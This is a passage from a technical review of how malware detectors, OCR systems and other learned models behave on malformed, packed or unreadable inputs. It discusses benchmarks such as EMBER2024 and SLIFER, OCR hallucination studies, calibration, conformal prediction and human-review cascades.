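Neither packing nor an odd header proves malice. *ViPER* (Qaiser, Tahir and colleagues, 2026) found packing in 76.20% of 100,000 malicious executables and 73.08% of 100,000 harmless ones. Installers and copy-protection tools pack files for legitimate reasons. *Trouble With Time* (Raff and Kapoor, 2026) compared the compilation dates in the headers of 2.9 million executables with the dates the files first reached VirusTotal. Large disagreements were about as common among harmless files as among malicious ones. Some developers replace the compilation date with a fixed marker so that the same source code always produces an identical file. Malformation may therefore be more weakly linked to malice in executables than in the PolySwarm PDFs, or not linked at all.

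### What researchers remove before testing

Many studies discard difficult files. *Malformer* (2026) excludes invalid executables, and *HilEnT* (2026) excludes packed malware from its self-collected dataset. Brahimi and colleagues removed 9,636 of their 200,000 files for corrupted structure or too few imported functions before splitting the data into training and test sets. Their accuracy of 95.35% is therefore *a*, the accuracy on accepted inputs. If a deployed version misclassified every removed file, its overall accuracy would be 90.8%.

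Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Certified Malware Detection*, removed or corrected corrupted files. They also made the extraction step replace invalid characters in text instead of raising an exception. This keeps more files in the system, but the classifier gets no sign that anything was replaced. Their main contribution is a guarantee that limited changes to a file's features cannot change the verdict. A failed extraction can alter most of the features at once, so it would probably fall outside that guarantee.

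*Binary-30K* (2025) is an exception because it keeps 1,708 files (5.73% of the collection) whose format its tools could not identify. Some have deliberately malformed headers, but others are fragments of text or files in formats the tools don't support, so the percentage is not a failure rate for malware.

### EMBER2024: recording the parser's complaints

A feature extractor can also use parsing problems as evidence. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach in a public benchmark of 3,238,315 files, which include Android apps, Linux programs, PDFs and three kinds of Windows executable. Raff and Kapoor's executables came from this benchmark.

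All the files first appeared on VirusTotal between September 2023 and December 2024. The benchmark has 50,500 files for each of 64 weeks. The first 52 weeks form the training set and the last 12 the test set, so a classifier can't train on files newer than those it is tested on. A file counts as harmless if no antivirus product flagged it in a scan at least 30 days after it appeared, and as malicious if at least five unrelated products did. Joyce and colleagues discarded files that fell in between, which probably makes the test easier than detecting malware in practice.

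Their program describes each Windows executable with 2,568 numbers, 88 of which record parser errors and warnings. They added these 88 because many malicious executables, especially packed or modified ones, may not parse correctly. A classifier can then learn from labelled examples which warnings tend to accompany malware and which come from harmless but carelessly built software. This amounts to training on malformed files rather than only on clean ones.

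If the parser can't process a file at all, the program falls back on features that need no parsing:

- the file's size, its first four bytes and its entropy, which measures how unpredictable the bytes are, from 0 (one value repeated) to 8 (random)
- a histogram of byte values, and another that combines byte values with local entropy
- statistics about readable text, including searches for 76 patterns such as web addresses

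The surviving features fill the first 696 positions, and the other 1,872 are zero. The 88 parsing warnings are not among the surviving features, so they are apparently blank for these files even though parsing failed completely.

Android, Linux and PDF files always get the reduced set, because the parser handles only Windows executables. Each row of the table gives results for a classifier built from decision trees and trained on that file type. ROC AUC is another name for AUROC, the ranking measure from the comparison of pathology models. The challenge files are malware that antivirus products initially missed.

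| Files | Features | ROC AUC, test set | ROC AUC, challenge files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows | Full | 0.9982 | 0.9661 |
| Android | Reduced | 0.9868 | 0.9101 |
| Linux | Reduced | 0.9933 | 0.9311 |
| PDF | Reduced | 0.9912 | 0.9066 |

The reduced features work surprisingly well on the ordinary test set, but the classifiers were trained on 208,000 Android apps, 26,000 Linux programs and 52,000 PDFs, all labelled and described in the same reduced form. These results are not evidence that a classifier trained on well-formed Windows executables can handle malformed ones. Such a classifier would receive 1,872 zeros in place of the measurements it was trained on, and it might treat the zeros as meaning that the program has no sections or imports. Joyce and colleagues give no separate results for executables that failed to parse, or for a classifier without the 88 warning features.

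### Malware that every scanner missed

The challenge set consists of 6,315 malicious files that none of the roughly 70 antivirus products on VirusTotal flagged at first. At least 30 days later, enough products flagged them for the files to be labelled malicious. Joyce and colleagues mixed these files with the harmless files from the ordinary test set. For Windows executables, the classifier's PR AUC fell from 0.9983 to 0.6354. PR AUC summarises precision, the share of flagged files that are malicious, across all detection rates.

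Part of that fall comes from the mix of malicious and harmless files. Half of the ordinary test set is malicious, but the challenge test has only 4,844 malicious executables among 270,000 harmless ones. A detector that catches 94% of malicious files and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones would have a precision of about 99% on the ordinary mix and 63% on the challenge mix, even if the challenge files were no harder to classify.

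Another of their experiments shows that the mix of malicious and harmless files can't be the main cause. They tested a classifier on 303,000 harmless files and 2,709 malicious ones from families absent from its training data. Malware was even rarer in this test, yet PR AUC was 0.8992, compared with 0.5722 for a similar classifier on the challenge files of all formats. ROC AUC, which doesn't depend on the mix, was also lower on the challenge files. For Windows files, the chance of ranking a harmless file above a malicious one rose from about 0.2% to 3.4%.

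The challenge files may be hard for a reason unrelated to malformation. Joyce and colleagues selected them because scanners had missed them, and did not count how many were malformed. A well-formed malicious program that closely resembles ordinary software would also qualify. The drop therefore shows how a detector performs on malware that looks harmless, and can't be used to estimate its accuracy on files that fail to parse.

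### Detectors that read bytes

MalConv, the model that started this line of work in 2017, turns each byte into a short list of numbers and passes a set of learned filters along the file. It keeps only the strongest response to each filter. A strong sign of malice in one part of the file can therefore survive damage elsewhere, though a single damaged stretch can also affect the classification, as the theory section explained. Later models used deeper networks or could process much longer files.

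In *Bytes to Threats*, Eljamal and Hendawi (2026) adapted ByteFormer, the model used in most of the experiments on damaged JPEGs. They took a version trained on image files and trained it further on Windows executables from a public collection of 201,549 files. The resulting detector, MalwareFormer, averages responses across the file instead of keeping the strongest ones. It correctly classified 98.35% of the test files, compared with 97.98% for AvastNet, an older byte-level network, and 95.71% for a version of MalConv.

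All three read only the first 50,000 bytes of each file. Raising MalwareFormer's limit to 200,000 bytes changed its accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Eljamal and Hendawi's procedure begins with an integrity check of the dataset, so the test set may contain few damaged files.

They also broke down the errors by the entropy of the bytes that the model read:

| Entropy | Files | Harmless files flagged | Malicious files missed |
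|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | 86 | 0.00% | 1.82% |
| 2–4 | 1,279 | 0.97% | 2.54% |
| 4–5 | 3,165 | 1.17% | 1.54% |
| 5–6 | 6,044 | 1.34% | 3.30% |
| 6–7 | 14,648 | 2.07% | 1.62% |
| 7–8 | 5,011 | 14.24% | 0.08% |

Most files in the last row are probably packed or encrypted. Accuracy there was 99.06%, the highest of any row, although the model flagged one harmless file in seven. The three percentages imply that only about 300 of the 5,011 files were harmless, so around 43 false alarms hardly affected accuracy. The model seems to have learned that high entropy means malware, which was nearly always true in this collection.

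The rule would work poorly on Qaiser and colleagues' files, where packing was almost equally common in harmless and malicious files. With equal numbers of harmless and malicious files and the same error rates, accuracy in the last row would fall to about 93%, and nearly all the errors would be false alarms.

Qaiser and colleagues' own detector, ViPER, turns each file into a greyscale image with one pixel per byte, then shrinks the image to a fixed size. Its accuracy averaged 85.2% over the two classes, far below MalwareFormer's. The whole gap can't be attributed to packing, because shrinking the image discards much of the file and the file collections differ in other ways. ViPER also learned to tell packed from unpacked files almost perfectly, but this raised its accuracy on malware by only a quarter of a point.

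Packed files also complicate the distinction between malformed and destroyed inputs. A packed program is complete, since Windows can run it. But a detector that reads the file without running it may find almost no usable pattern in the encrypted part, and must then rely on the rest of the file.

### Which bytes the verdict depends on

A byte-level detector can also classify files correctly by relying on bytes that have no bearing on what the program does. In *Empirical Quantification of Spurious Correlations in Malware Detection*, Perasso, Lozza and colleagues (2025) measured how much two such networks, MalConv and BBDNN, rely on these bytes. BBDNN is deeper than MalConv and reads the first 100 kilobytes of a file.

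Perasso and colleagues used integrated gradients, a method that starts from an empty file and moves in small steps towards the real one. At each step it measures how sensitive the output is to each byte, and the average over the steps is that byte's relevance. They then added up the relevance in different parts of the file, including the slack bytes, which are filler that a compiler leaves between sections, and the DOS header, which remains only for compatibility with very old systems.

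| Network and files | Code | Slack bytes | DOS header |
|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv, harmless | 53.9% | 25.7% | 4.9% |
| MalConv, malicious | 51.1% | 9.1% | 7.1% |
| BBDNN, harmless | 48.0% | 40.8% | 2.3% |
| BBDNN, malicious | 55.3% | 11.2% | 2.7% |

Only about half of the relevance fell on the program's code. For harmless files, BBDNN assigned almost as much relevance to the filler as to the code. The harmless files all came from the system folder of a fresh Windows 11 installation, so they may share layout patterns that have little to do with being harmless. A detector that learned these patterns could do well on a test set from the same source but badly on harmless software from elsewhere.

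The study is small, with 420 files and two networks, and its authors call it preliminary. They did not correct for region size, so a larger region can have more total relevance simply because it contains more bytes. High relevance also doesn't prove that changing the filler would change the verdict. Still, the study suggests that a byte-level detector might ignore a change that stops the program from running, yet react to a change in bytes that the program never uses.

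### The closest test of unparseable executables

Ponte, Trizna and colleagues (2024), in *SLIFER*, objected to discarding files that crash the feature extractor, since a working scanner must give its users an answer. Their scanner passes each file through a series of detectors and stops at the first alarm. It starts with hand-written signatures, then runs MalConv, then a decision-tree model that uses an older version of the EMBER features. The last stage runs the program in an emulator and classifies its behaviour.

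They tested the parts separately on two collections. For the tree model, they scored the failures first as harmless and then as malicious.

| | First collection | Second collection |
|---|---|---|
| Files | 8,428 | 27,500 |
| Tree model: extraction failed | 5.4% | 0.036% |
| Tree model: malicious files caught | 91% | 75% |
| Tree model: false alarms, failures passed as harmless | 0.41% | 0.28% |
| Tree model: false alarms, failures flagged as malicious | 12% | 0.36% |
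| MalConv: malicious files caught | 78% | 74% |
| MalConv: false alarms | 2.0% | 4.8% |

The same software's failure rate differed by a factor of 150 between the two collections. In the first, the software failed on roughly 455 files. The jump in false alarms implies that about 400 of these were harmless, even though harmless files made up only 41% of the collection. The harmless files came from GitHub and clean Windows installations, so probably no one had damaged them to avoid detection. This is the opposite of the pattern in the PolySwarm PDFs, so a developer can't assume either pattern without checking.

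Ponte and colleagues recommend treating failures as harmless, and these figures support them. Flagging failures would have raised detection in the first collection by only one point, to 92%, and produced 29 times as many false alarms. But the rule helps attackers who can make the scanner fail. In one test, the researchers used 388 malicious files altered to get past the tree model. The full scanner caught all of them before the alteration and 86% after it. It would have caught 93% of the altered files if failures had counted as malicious. The extra failures happened in the emulator, the least reliable stage, which on its own could not process 39% of the first collection and 45% of the second.

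MalConv returned an answer for every file, but the results do not report its score on the 455 files that broke the tree model. The failure rates suggest that it did not catch most of the malicious ones, though this is only a rough estimate. In the combined scanner, a file that the signatures or MalConv flagged never reached the tree model, so catching most of those files should have noticeably reduced the number of failures. Without the emulator stage, failures dropped only from 5.4% to 5.3% of the collection, or by about eight files.

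About 55 of the 455 files were malicious. MalConv and the signatures together caught roughly 15% of these at best, compared with MalConv's 78% on the whole collection. False alarms at MalConv's usual rate would alone account for about eight flagged files, so it may have caught almost none of the malicious ones. These estimates have a wide margin of error because the published figures are rounded, but even the most favourable reading puts the detection rate at about half.

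This is evidence against the idea that a byte-level model can simply take over when the parser fails, but it is weak because it comes from only a few dozen malicious files and one old network. Ponte and colleagues used a pretrained MalConv, so they did not control whether its training data included such files. The files that the parser could not process may also have been hard to classify for other reasons. ByteFormer did far better on lightly damaged JPEGs, but that damage was random and did not make the pictures themselves harder to classify.

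### What the operators of a scanner see

A company that runs a detector often can't tell at first whether the model has got worse or the data have changed. *AI Total* (Sopan and Berlin, 2021) describes the system that the security company Sophos built to find out. It shows each model's detection rate, its false alarms, and the share of incoming files it successfully scanned. If that share is too low, a red border warns the user not to trust the other figures.

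In one case, the detection rate of the model for Microsoft Office files suddenly dropped. The data scientists found a surge of incoming files, most of them Excel documents, and most of the missed malware was also in Excel files. Many of these files were malformed, and the model had failed to scan them. When the team left Excel files out of the calculation, performance looked normal. That was a sensible way to locate the fault, but it also removed the files the model had failed to scan from the score, even though customers were still receiving them.

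Sophos also compared its models with other companies' products, which raised the same difficulty. Products can be compared fairly only on files they have all scanned, and adding more products leaves fewer such files. Sopan and Berlin let users choose what share of the products must have scanned a file for it to be included. Requiring a high share makes the comparison fair but limits it to easy files. Lowering the share keeps the hard files, but the products are then compared on different sets of files.

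Labels are also a problem, because they depend partly on a weighted vote among those same products. If most of the products can't scan a malformed file, its label is unreliable or missing. The files needed to measure *b*, the accuracy on rejected inputs, are therefore also the hardest to label. The models in this report are long out of date, but the labeling problem is the same for any model.

In the other case, no scans failed, but a data scientist noticed that the PDF model was catching unusually few files from one malware family. The files were PDFs inside Gzip archives. Another part of the system unpacked such archives, but the model received the archive itself and scored its compressed bytes as if they were a PDF. Every score looked ordinary, and the fault was found only because somebody had broken down the results by family.

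## Whether a learned system signals that it has failed

Sophos's PDF model scored compressed archives as if they were PDFs, and the scores looked like any others. A strict PDF parser would have stopped at the first bytes, because a Gzip file doesn't begin with `%PDF-`, and returned an error instead of a result, probably with the reason. A model's wrong answer has the same form as its right ones (a class, a number or a fluent sentence), so the next program can't detect the error from its form.

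Standard parsers also make silent errors, as pdftotext did on Allison's conference paper, but they have rules that an input can break. Some learned parsers have no such rules. Researchers have used reinforcement learning to train networks that parse files in an unknown format. Such a network merges neighbouring tokens step by step and earns a reward for building structures that occur often in the collection. A poor merge lowers the reward but never halts the parse. This makes training easier, but it also lets the trained network parse any sentence, so a completed parse is no evidence that the sentence belongs to the format. To find abnormal sentences, the developers had to extract explicit rules from the network and check each sentence against them.

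### Invented text on unreadable pages

Optical character recognition (OCR) converts pictures of pages into text. Many current OCR systems are vision-language models, which take an image as input and generate text one piece at a time. They often generate text even when the page has nothing to read.

Poznanski, Soldaini and Lo (2025) report in *olmOCR 2* that a bug in their data loader skipped every blank page during training, and the resulting model invented text when given one. They fixed the bug and retrained the model, but its benchmark score stayed at 78.5, so the score could not have been used to detect the fault or the repair. The skipped pages had no effect on the training loss, just as rejected files have none, and blank pages apparently had little effect on the benchmark score.

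Models told to mark unreadable text don't reliably do so. Gardella, Mariño and colleagues (2026), in *When Low CER is Not Enough*, ran 17 OCR systems on 175 pages of microfilm scans from an archive produced mainly during Uruguay's military dictatorship. They told the models that accepted free-form instructions not to invent text and to write "[ilegible]" for anything unreadable. In one region with no recoverable text, most of the models they show still wrote plausible words, which differed from model to model. In lists of names, some models added people who were not in the document. Investigators use such archives to document human rights abuses, and for them an added name may well be worse than a gap.

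These failures don't show up in median scores. The character error rate is the number of single-character corrections a transcription needs, divided by the length of the correct text. Qwen 3.6 had the lowest median error rate, 1.72%, but its mean was 11.17% because it failed badly on a few pages. DocTR, a traditional OCR system, had a higher median (5.74%) but a slightly lower mean (10.23%). Gardella and colleagues give examples of the invented text but don't count how often it occurs.

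*GlotOCR Bench* (Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues, 2026) counts a related failure. It tested 14 models on short texts in 158 writing systems, most of them rare in training data. Averaged over the writing systems, only 12.5% of the outputs were in the correct one, while 68.4% were in a different one, 13.1% were junk such as loops of digits, and 6.0% were empty. The prompt asked for no commentary, which may have discouraged explanations, but the models could always return nothing. One model, dots.ocr, did so 42.1% of the time and still tied for the best accuracy on the rare writing systems, so its empty answers seem to have lowered its accuracy little.

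An operator who knows which alphabet to expect could catch most of these errors with a simple check. Simple checks could also catch some failures that Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues (2026), in *Reading or Guessing?*, found only in vision-language models, such as endless repetition and Latin letters in Arabic lines. Errors that replace one real word with another are harder to catch. Karamolegkou and colleagues scrambled letters in clearly printed Greek and Arabic text and compared each system's output with the scrambled version. Error rates rose by 2.5 to 6.1 percentage points for two traditional recognisers and by 10.6 to 42.5 points for five vision-language models. The vision-language models' error rates probably rose more because these models turn nonsense into plausible words, which *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (2026) calls "silent rewriting", although unfamiliar letter sequences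 may also be harder for them to read.

A model may not signal failure even when the image is missing altogether. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and other models about images that they had not attached. On average, the models described visual details with no sign of doubt more than 60% of the time. With extra instructions of the kind common in evaluations, most did so 90% to 100% of the time. Newer models have since replaced these, so the exact rates may be out of date. Ordinary testing misses the problem because models can often answer correctly without the images. On six benchmarks, four models kept on average 70% to 80% of their accuracy when the images were removed. A correct answer is therefore weak evidence that a model used the image.

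### Training a model to decline

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, trace these invented answers to the training objective. Let *Q* be the question, *V* the image and *A* the answer. The lowest average loss a model can reach is *H*(*A*|*Q*,*V*) if it uses the image and *H*(*A*|*Q*) if it ignores it, where *H* measures the remaining uncertainty about the answer. The difference,

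*H*(*A*|*Q*) − *H*(*A*|*Q*,*V*) = *I*(*A*;*V*|*Q*),

is the information that the image adds once the question is known. If most answers are easy to guess from the question, this quantity is small, and training hardly penalises a model that ignores the image. The training data also contain no questions with missing or mismatched images, so the loss doesn't depend on how the model responds to them.

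Their main remedy is to add those cases to the training data. They pair each training question with the right image, a blank one, a wrong image of the same kind and an unrelated image, and train the model to decline the last three. In 15 training runs covering ten models, the share of invented answers on the three invalid kinds fell from 45–88% to 3–18%. It fell to zero on blank images. Most of the remaining errors were on wrong images of the same kind, such as another patient's X-ray. General training in refusal did not have this effect, so the models apparently needed examples of the specific failure.

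The method also made models decline some valid images. In four runs of one model that differed only in their random seed, the share of valid images declined ranged from 3.5% to 25%. Partly damaged pages are harder still, because the model should read some passages and decline others. *Seeing is Believing?* (2025) introduces a test of this with degraded identity cards, invoices and prescriptions, marked pixel by pixel to show which parts remain reliable.

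### An audit of two document parsers

Learned systems also fail silently when nearly all of the page is intact. In *How Do Document Parsers Break?*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) audited MinerU and PP-StructureV3, two largely learned parsers, which divide a page image into blocks (text, titles, tables, figures and equations) and read the text in each. They applied 29 kinds of disturbance to each of 1,000 pages and compared each parser's output on the disturbed page with its output on the original.

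A block counts as preserved if a block in the new output overlaps it and shares enough of its text. The overlap must be at least 10% of the area the two blocks cover together. The longest sequence of characters that appears in the same order in both blocks must be at least half as long as the text of the longer block. A 100-character paragraph that loses a 40-character line still meets the text requirement, because 60% of it remains. The structural loss is the share of blocks that are not preserved.

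Across the 29 disturbances, structural loss explained the character error rate much better than affected area, the usual measure of damage. Structural loss had an R² (the share of variation that a straight line accounts for) of 0.727 for MinerU and 0.916 for PP-StructureV3, compared with 0.384 and 0.110 for affected area.

Part of that advantage comes from how the measures are defined, because the character error rate and the structural loss both compare the same two outputs. For PP-StructureV3, R² was 0.900 using only blocks that kept their position but lost their text, and 0.186 using only blocks that lost their position, so the result is close to predicting text errors from text errors. The MinerU result is more informative because lost positions alone gave an R² of 0.927.

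The effect on question answering is better evidence, because it doesn't depend on how the researchers define a lost block. They wrote 975 questions from the parsers' clean output and had a language model answer them from the parsed text. One version of each page had small marks placed to disrupt its structure, and another had erasures of nearly equal area.

| Parser and page | Area affected | Questions answered exactly | Answer missing from parsed text | Answer in top five search results |
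|---|---|---|---|---|
| MinerU, clean | 0% | 63.5% | 0% | 94.6% |
| MinerU, small erasure | 0.10% | 63.1% | 1.1% | 93.8% |
| MinerU, structural marks | 0.11% | 56.2% | 13.7% | 81.0% |
| MinerU, large erasure | 16.61% | 38.8% | 36.8% | 58.8% |
| PP-StructureV3, clean | 0% | 63.6% | 0% | 94.7% |
| PP-StructureV3, small erasure | 0.10% | 63.1% | 2.3% | 92.9% |
| PP-StructureV3, structural marks | 0.11% | 58.1% | 12.2% | 83.1% |
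| PP-StructureV3, large erasure | 16.61% | 38.4% | 39.6% | 57.9% |

Structural marks covering about a thousandth of the page lowered accuracy by 7.3 and 5.5 points, while erasures of nearly the same size lowered it by 0.4 and 0.5. A thin mark through a line of text can make a parser skip the line and join the text on either side. The output then reads as continuous prose, so a person checking it would have to look at the page to notice the missing line. The researchers repeated the comparison on 80 pages with PaddleOCR-VL-1.6, a vision-language model. Structural marks again destroyed more blocks than erasures of equal size, by 5.6 percentage points, but the differences in question answering were too small to distinguish from chance.

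Chen and colleagues also tested whether their measures could help choose which pages to repair when only a few can be repaired. They ranked 349 pages with structural marks and replaced the parser's output for the 35 ranked worst with its output from clean copies. Ranking by structural loss recovered 35% of the lost question-answering accuracy for MinerU and 65% for PP-StructureV3, while choosing pages at random recovered about 10%. But calculating structural loss requires a clean copy of the page, and an operator who had one wouldn't need the warning. Counting the blocks that a mark touches doesn't require a clean copy. It recovered 24% for PP-StructureV3 but did no better than chance for MinerU, and an operator would still have to find the marks. The audit is therefore useful for testing a parser before release, but it doesn't detect failures during live use.

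### Confidence thresholds

The simplest live alarm is the model's own confidence. The system answers when its confidence *c*(*x*) is at least some threshold *t* and abstains otherwise. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) defines the two quantities that a developer then has to report together:

coverage = Pr[*c*(*X*) ≥ *t*], and selective risk = the average loss on inputs with *c*(*X*) ≥ *t*.

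High accuracy on answered inputs means little without the coverage, the share of inputs answered, because a system can achieve it by answering only easy inputs. The paper recommends choosing the threshold for answering on one set of labelled data and testing it once on another.

The best threshold depends on costs. If a silent error costs *C*<sub>error</sub> and an abstention costs *C*<sub>abstain</sub>, an answer with probability *p* of being right has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*C*<sub>error</sub>. The system should answer only if

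1 − *p* < *C*<sub>abstain</sub>/*C*<sub>error</sub>.

If an error is ten times as bad as an abstention, a system should answer only when it is more than 90% likely to be right. This is a simple form of Chow's rule, which *Edges Before Embeddings* (2026) describes as the optimal policy when the penalty for abstaining is fixed.

The rule needs a true probability, but a network's confidence is often too high. Calibration error measures this gap by grouping predictions by confidence, taking the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaging the differences, weighted by group size. A common correction, temperature scaling, divides the network's raw outputs by a single constant fitted on held-out data. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification*, measured how well this correction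 works when the data shift. The table gives percentages for networks with standard training.

| Test data | Accuracy | Calibration error | Error after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office-Home, familiar visual styles | 63.2 | 18.6 | 3.1 |
| Office-Home, new visual style | 34.2 | 36.5 | 15.1 |
| Camelyon17, new hospital | 86.8 | 12.2 | 6.2 |
| iWildCam, new cameras | 77.5 | 15.0 | 3.6 |
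| CIFAR-10-C, corrupted photos | 74.1 | 23.5 | 17.2 |
| Tiny-ImageNet-C, corrupted photos | 24.3 | 25.8 | 36.2 |

On Office-Home, which has pictures of everyday objects in four styles, temperature scaling left little calibration error on familiar styles but five times as much on a new one. It worked fairly well on images from new cameras. On artificially corrupted photographs, the closest of these tests to file damage, it removed little of the error in one case and increased it in the other. Zhang and colleagues' training method, which filters fine detail from some training images, reduced the error on Tiny-ImageNet-C to 11.2% after scaling, still far too high for a rule that depends on distinguishing 90% confidence from 95%.

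A confidence threshold can still work for an overconfident model if the model ranks its right answers above its wrong ones. A developer with labelled malformed files can then choose a higher threshold for them, but changing the threshold can't fix a poor ranking. For OCR, *Geometric Risk Control for Vision-Language Model OCR* (2026) notes that a model's internal confidence can be too high on invented text, so its system makes controlled changes to the image and uses the responses to decide whether to release a transcription. Comparing two models might work similarly, since Gardella and colleagues found that different models wrote different words where there was nothing to read.

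### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Unlike a confidence score, an OOD detector estimates how much an input differs from the training data, and flags the input if the estimate passes a threshold. Its developer usually has no examples of the inputs it must flag.

Because of that lack of examples, no algorithm can learn to detect out-of-distribution inputs in some settings, as Fang and Li (2024) prove in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*. They also give a condition that must hold before any algorithm can learn the task. One obstacle is overlap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. If both the usual supplier and an unknown one send handwritten invoices, no detector can always identify the sender from the page. Fang and Li add that some of the conditions behind their impossibility theorems may not hold in practice, and they identify cases in which learning is possible.

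Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, relax the requirement of uniform learnability, that one sample size be large enough for every distribution. Under non-uniform learnability, the required size can depend on the distribution, and several negative results become positive. But the developer still doesn't know the distribution, and so can't tell in advance how many examples will be enough.

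Most systems can already detect malformed files without a trained detector, because any file the parser rejects lies outside the distribution of training data filtered by that parser. A developer who replaces the parser with a byte-level model loses this signal, though it would often take little extra work to keep running the parser just to see whether it fails. A rejection means that accuracy measured on accepted files no longer applies, but the model's answer may still be right, as ByteFormer's results on lightly damaged JPEGs showed. The parser also won't catch data from a new hospital, or a page that parses but lacks a line.

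### Prediction sets and the assumption behind them

Conformal prediction returns a set of labels instead of one, with a guarantee about how often the set contains the right label. Statisticians call this frequency "coverage", but that word also refers to the share of inputs a system answers, so "hit rate" is a clearer name.

Suppose a developer wants a hit rate of 90% and has 99 labelled calibration files. Each file's score is 1 minus the probability the model gave to the right label, so a high score means a bad prediction. The developer takes the 90th smallest score as the threshold, say 0.85. For a new file, the set includes every label with a score of at most 0.85, which means a probability of at least 0.15.

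If the new file comes from the same source as the other 99, the score of its correct label is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. In 90 of those places the score doesn't exceed the threshold, so the set has a 90% chance of containing the correct label. This guarantee holds even for a bad model, which just produces larger sets, but it requires exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the 100 files is equally likely. A shift breaks this assumption. If the model does worse on damaged files, their scores land near the top of the ranking more often than they would under exchangeability.

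Correia and Louizos (2025), in *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport*, measured the result for a target hit rate of 90%. ImageNet-C contains artificially corrupted photographs of 1,000 kinds of object. The last column gives the set size after calibration on the shifted data itself, which restores the hit rate to about 90%.

| Test images | Hit rate | Average set size | Set size needed |
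|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C, mildest corruption | 78.7% | 2.7 | 10.7 |
| ImageNet-C, medium | 58.7% | 3.3 | 80.1 |
| ImageNet-C, most severe | 29.8% | 3.3 | 338.6 |
| iWildCam, new cameras | 79.6% | 24.4 | 51.6 |

The sets hardly grew between the mildest and the most severe corruption, while the hit rate fell by almost 49 points. This is the most worrying result, because a user might rely on larger sets as a warning that the images have got worse.

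Correia and Louizos reweight the calibration examples using unlabelled images from the new distribution. On the most severe corruptions, one version of their method raised the hit rate to 84.0%, with an average of about 266 labels per set. Sets that large are useless for identifying an object, but they do show that the model can't identify it.

Tsibulsky, Nevo and Shalit (2025), in *Set Valued Predictions For Robust Domain Generalization*, instead train on many domains and aim for prediction sets that work in almost every new one. They prove that without assumptions about the domains, even linear classifiers with two or more input features have an infinite VC dimension, so good results on the training domains do not, in general, guarantee good results on a new one. A finite number of training domains is enough if each class follows a bell curve whose shape differs across domains only in scale.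 A developer could treat each kind of file damage as a domain, but would need labelled files with many kinds of damage, and real damage may not fit the bell-curve assumption.

Adding malformed files to the calibration set in their usual proportion restores the guarantee only on average. If 4% of files are malformed, a hit rate of 92% on intact files and 42% on malformed ones still gives 0.96 × 0.92 + 0.04 × 0.42 = 0.90. Calibrating on malformed files separately is better, and a hundred or so labelled ones would be enough. If the model classifies these files poorly, many of its prediction sets will contain both "malicious" and "harmless", which amounts to abstaining. An attacker who chooses the next file can still break the guarantee.

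### A cascade that ends with a person

A cascade can treat the parser's rejection of a file as the first sign of failure and the model's low confidence as the second. Suppose the parser rejects 400 of 10,000 files. The ordinary pipeline handles the other 9,600 and gets 1% of them (96) wrong. A byte-level model processes the 400 rejected files. It has high confidence in 200 of its answers, of which 160 are right, and low confidence in the other 200, of which 80 are right. The cascade releases the high-confidence answers and sends the low-confidence cases to a person.

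Let an abstention cost 1 unit, the price of having a person deal with the file correctly, and let a silent error cost *c* units. The developer can choose between three policies for the rejected files:

| Policy | Silent errors | Files for a person | Cost | *c* = 1 | *c* = 3 | *c* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 160 | 0 | 160*c* | 160 | 480 | 1,600 |
| Answer if confident | 40 | 200 | 200 + 40*c* | 240 | 320 | 600 |
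| Answer nothing | 0 | 400 | 400 | 400 | 400 | 400 |

Answering everything gives the lowest loss when *c* is below about 1.7, and the cascade gives the lowest loss when *c* is between 1.7 and 5. Above 5, the fallback should not answer at all. These limits follow from Chow's rule, under which an answer is worth giving only if *c* is below 1 divided by the answer's error rate. That rate is 60% for the unsure answers (1/0.6 ≈ 1.7) and 20% for the confident ones (1/0.2 = 5). The same model therefore reduces the loss by 240 units in one application, by 80 in another and not at all in a third.

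Overconfidence can make the fallback worse than having none. Suppose the developer has tested the model only on intact files, where its confident answers are wrong 5% of the time. At *c* = 10, the developer expects the cascade to cost 200 + 10 × 10 = 300 units and installs it. It actually costs 600, which is 200 more than having no fallback. Checking a random sample of the confident answers would reveal the higher error rate. If 20 of 100 are wrong, the true rate is probably between 13% and 29%, far above 5%.

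The cascade also does not address the 96 errors on files that the parser accepted. These outnumber the 40 silent errors from the fallback, and at *c* = 10 they add 960 units to the total, more than the entire fallback does. A developer who wants fewer silent errors may gain more from better warnings on ordinary files than from any change to how rejected files are handled.

### When to reject outright

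Rejecting a file is better when even the fallback's most confident answers are wrong too often, given the harm an error would do. A program that pays invoices is a likely example, because a wrong amount can cost far more than a minute of typing. If nobody has measured the error rate on rejected files, the developer can't apply Chow's rule and should keep rejecting them until someone has.

Abstaining is also better when the sender can easily try again. *Edges Before Embeddings* argues that when a receipt is unreadable, asking the sender to retake the photograph is usually better than guessing what the receipt says. Retaking it takes a few seconds, and the second photograph contains information that no model could recover from the first. The same applies to an interrupted upload, but not to a PDF from 2002 whose author can't be found.

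If the information is gone from a file, a human reviewer can't recover it either, so the system should report the loss rather than send the file for review. It can also report a partial loss, by marking one line of a page as illegible and transcribing the rest.

The case for rejection is stronger when there are attackers, as advocates of strict parsing argue, because an attacker can search for a malformed file that the fallback misclassifies with high confidence and then send it repeatedly. The error rate measured on past files is then a poor guide to the next one. But a malware scanner has to block the files it rejects, which can greatly increase false alarms, as it did in Ponte and colleagues' first collection. An operator who can't accept more false alarms needs a person or a second detector to check the rejected files.

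A search engine for old documents is at the other extreme. A few wrong words in its index do little harm, but a document with no text cannot be found, so the fallback should return text for nearly every document it receives. The index can also record that the text came from a fallback and link to the original page. This doesn't make the text more accurate, but it reduces the harm from errors because readers who rely on the passage know to check it.
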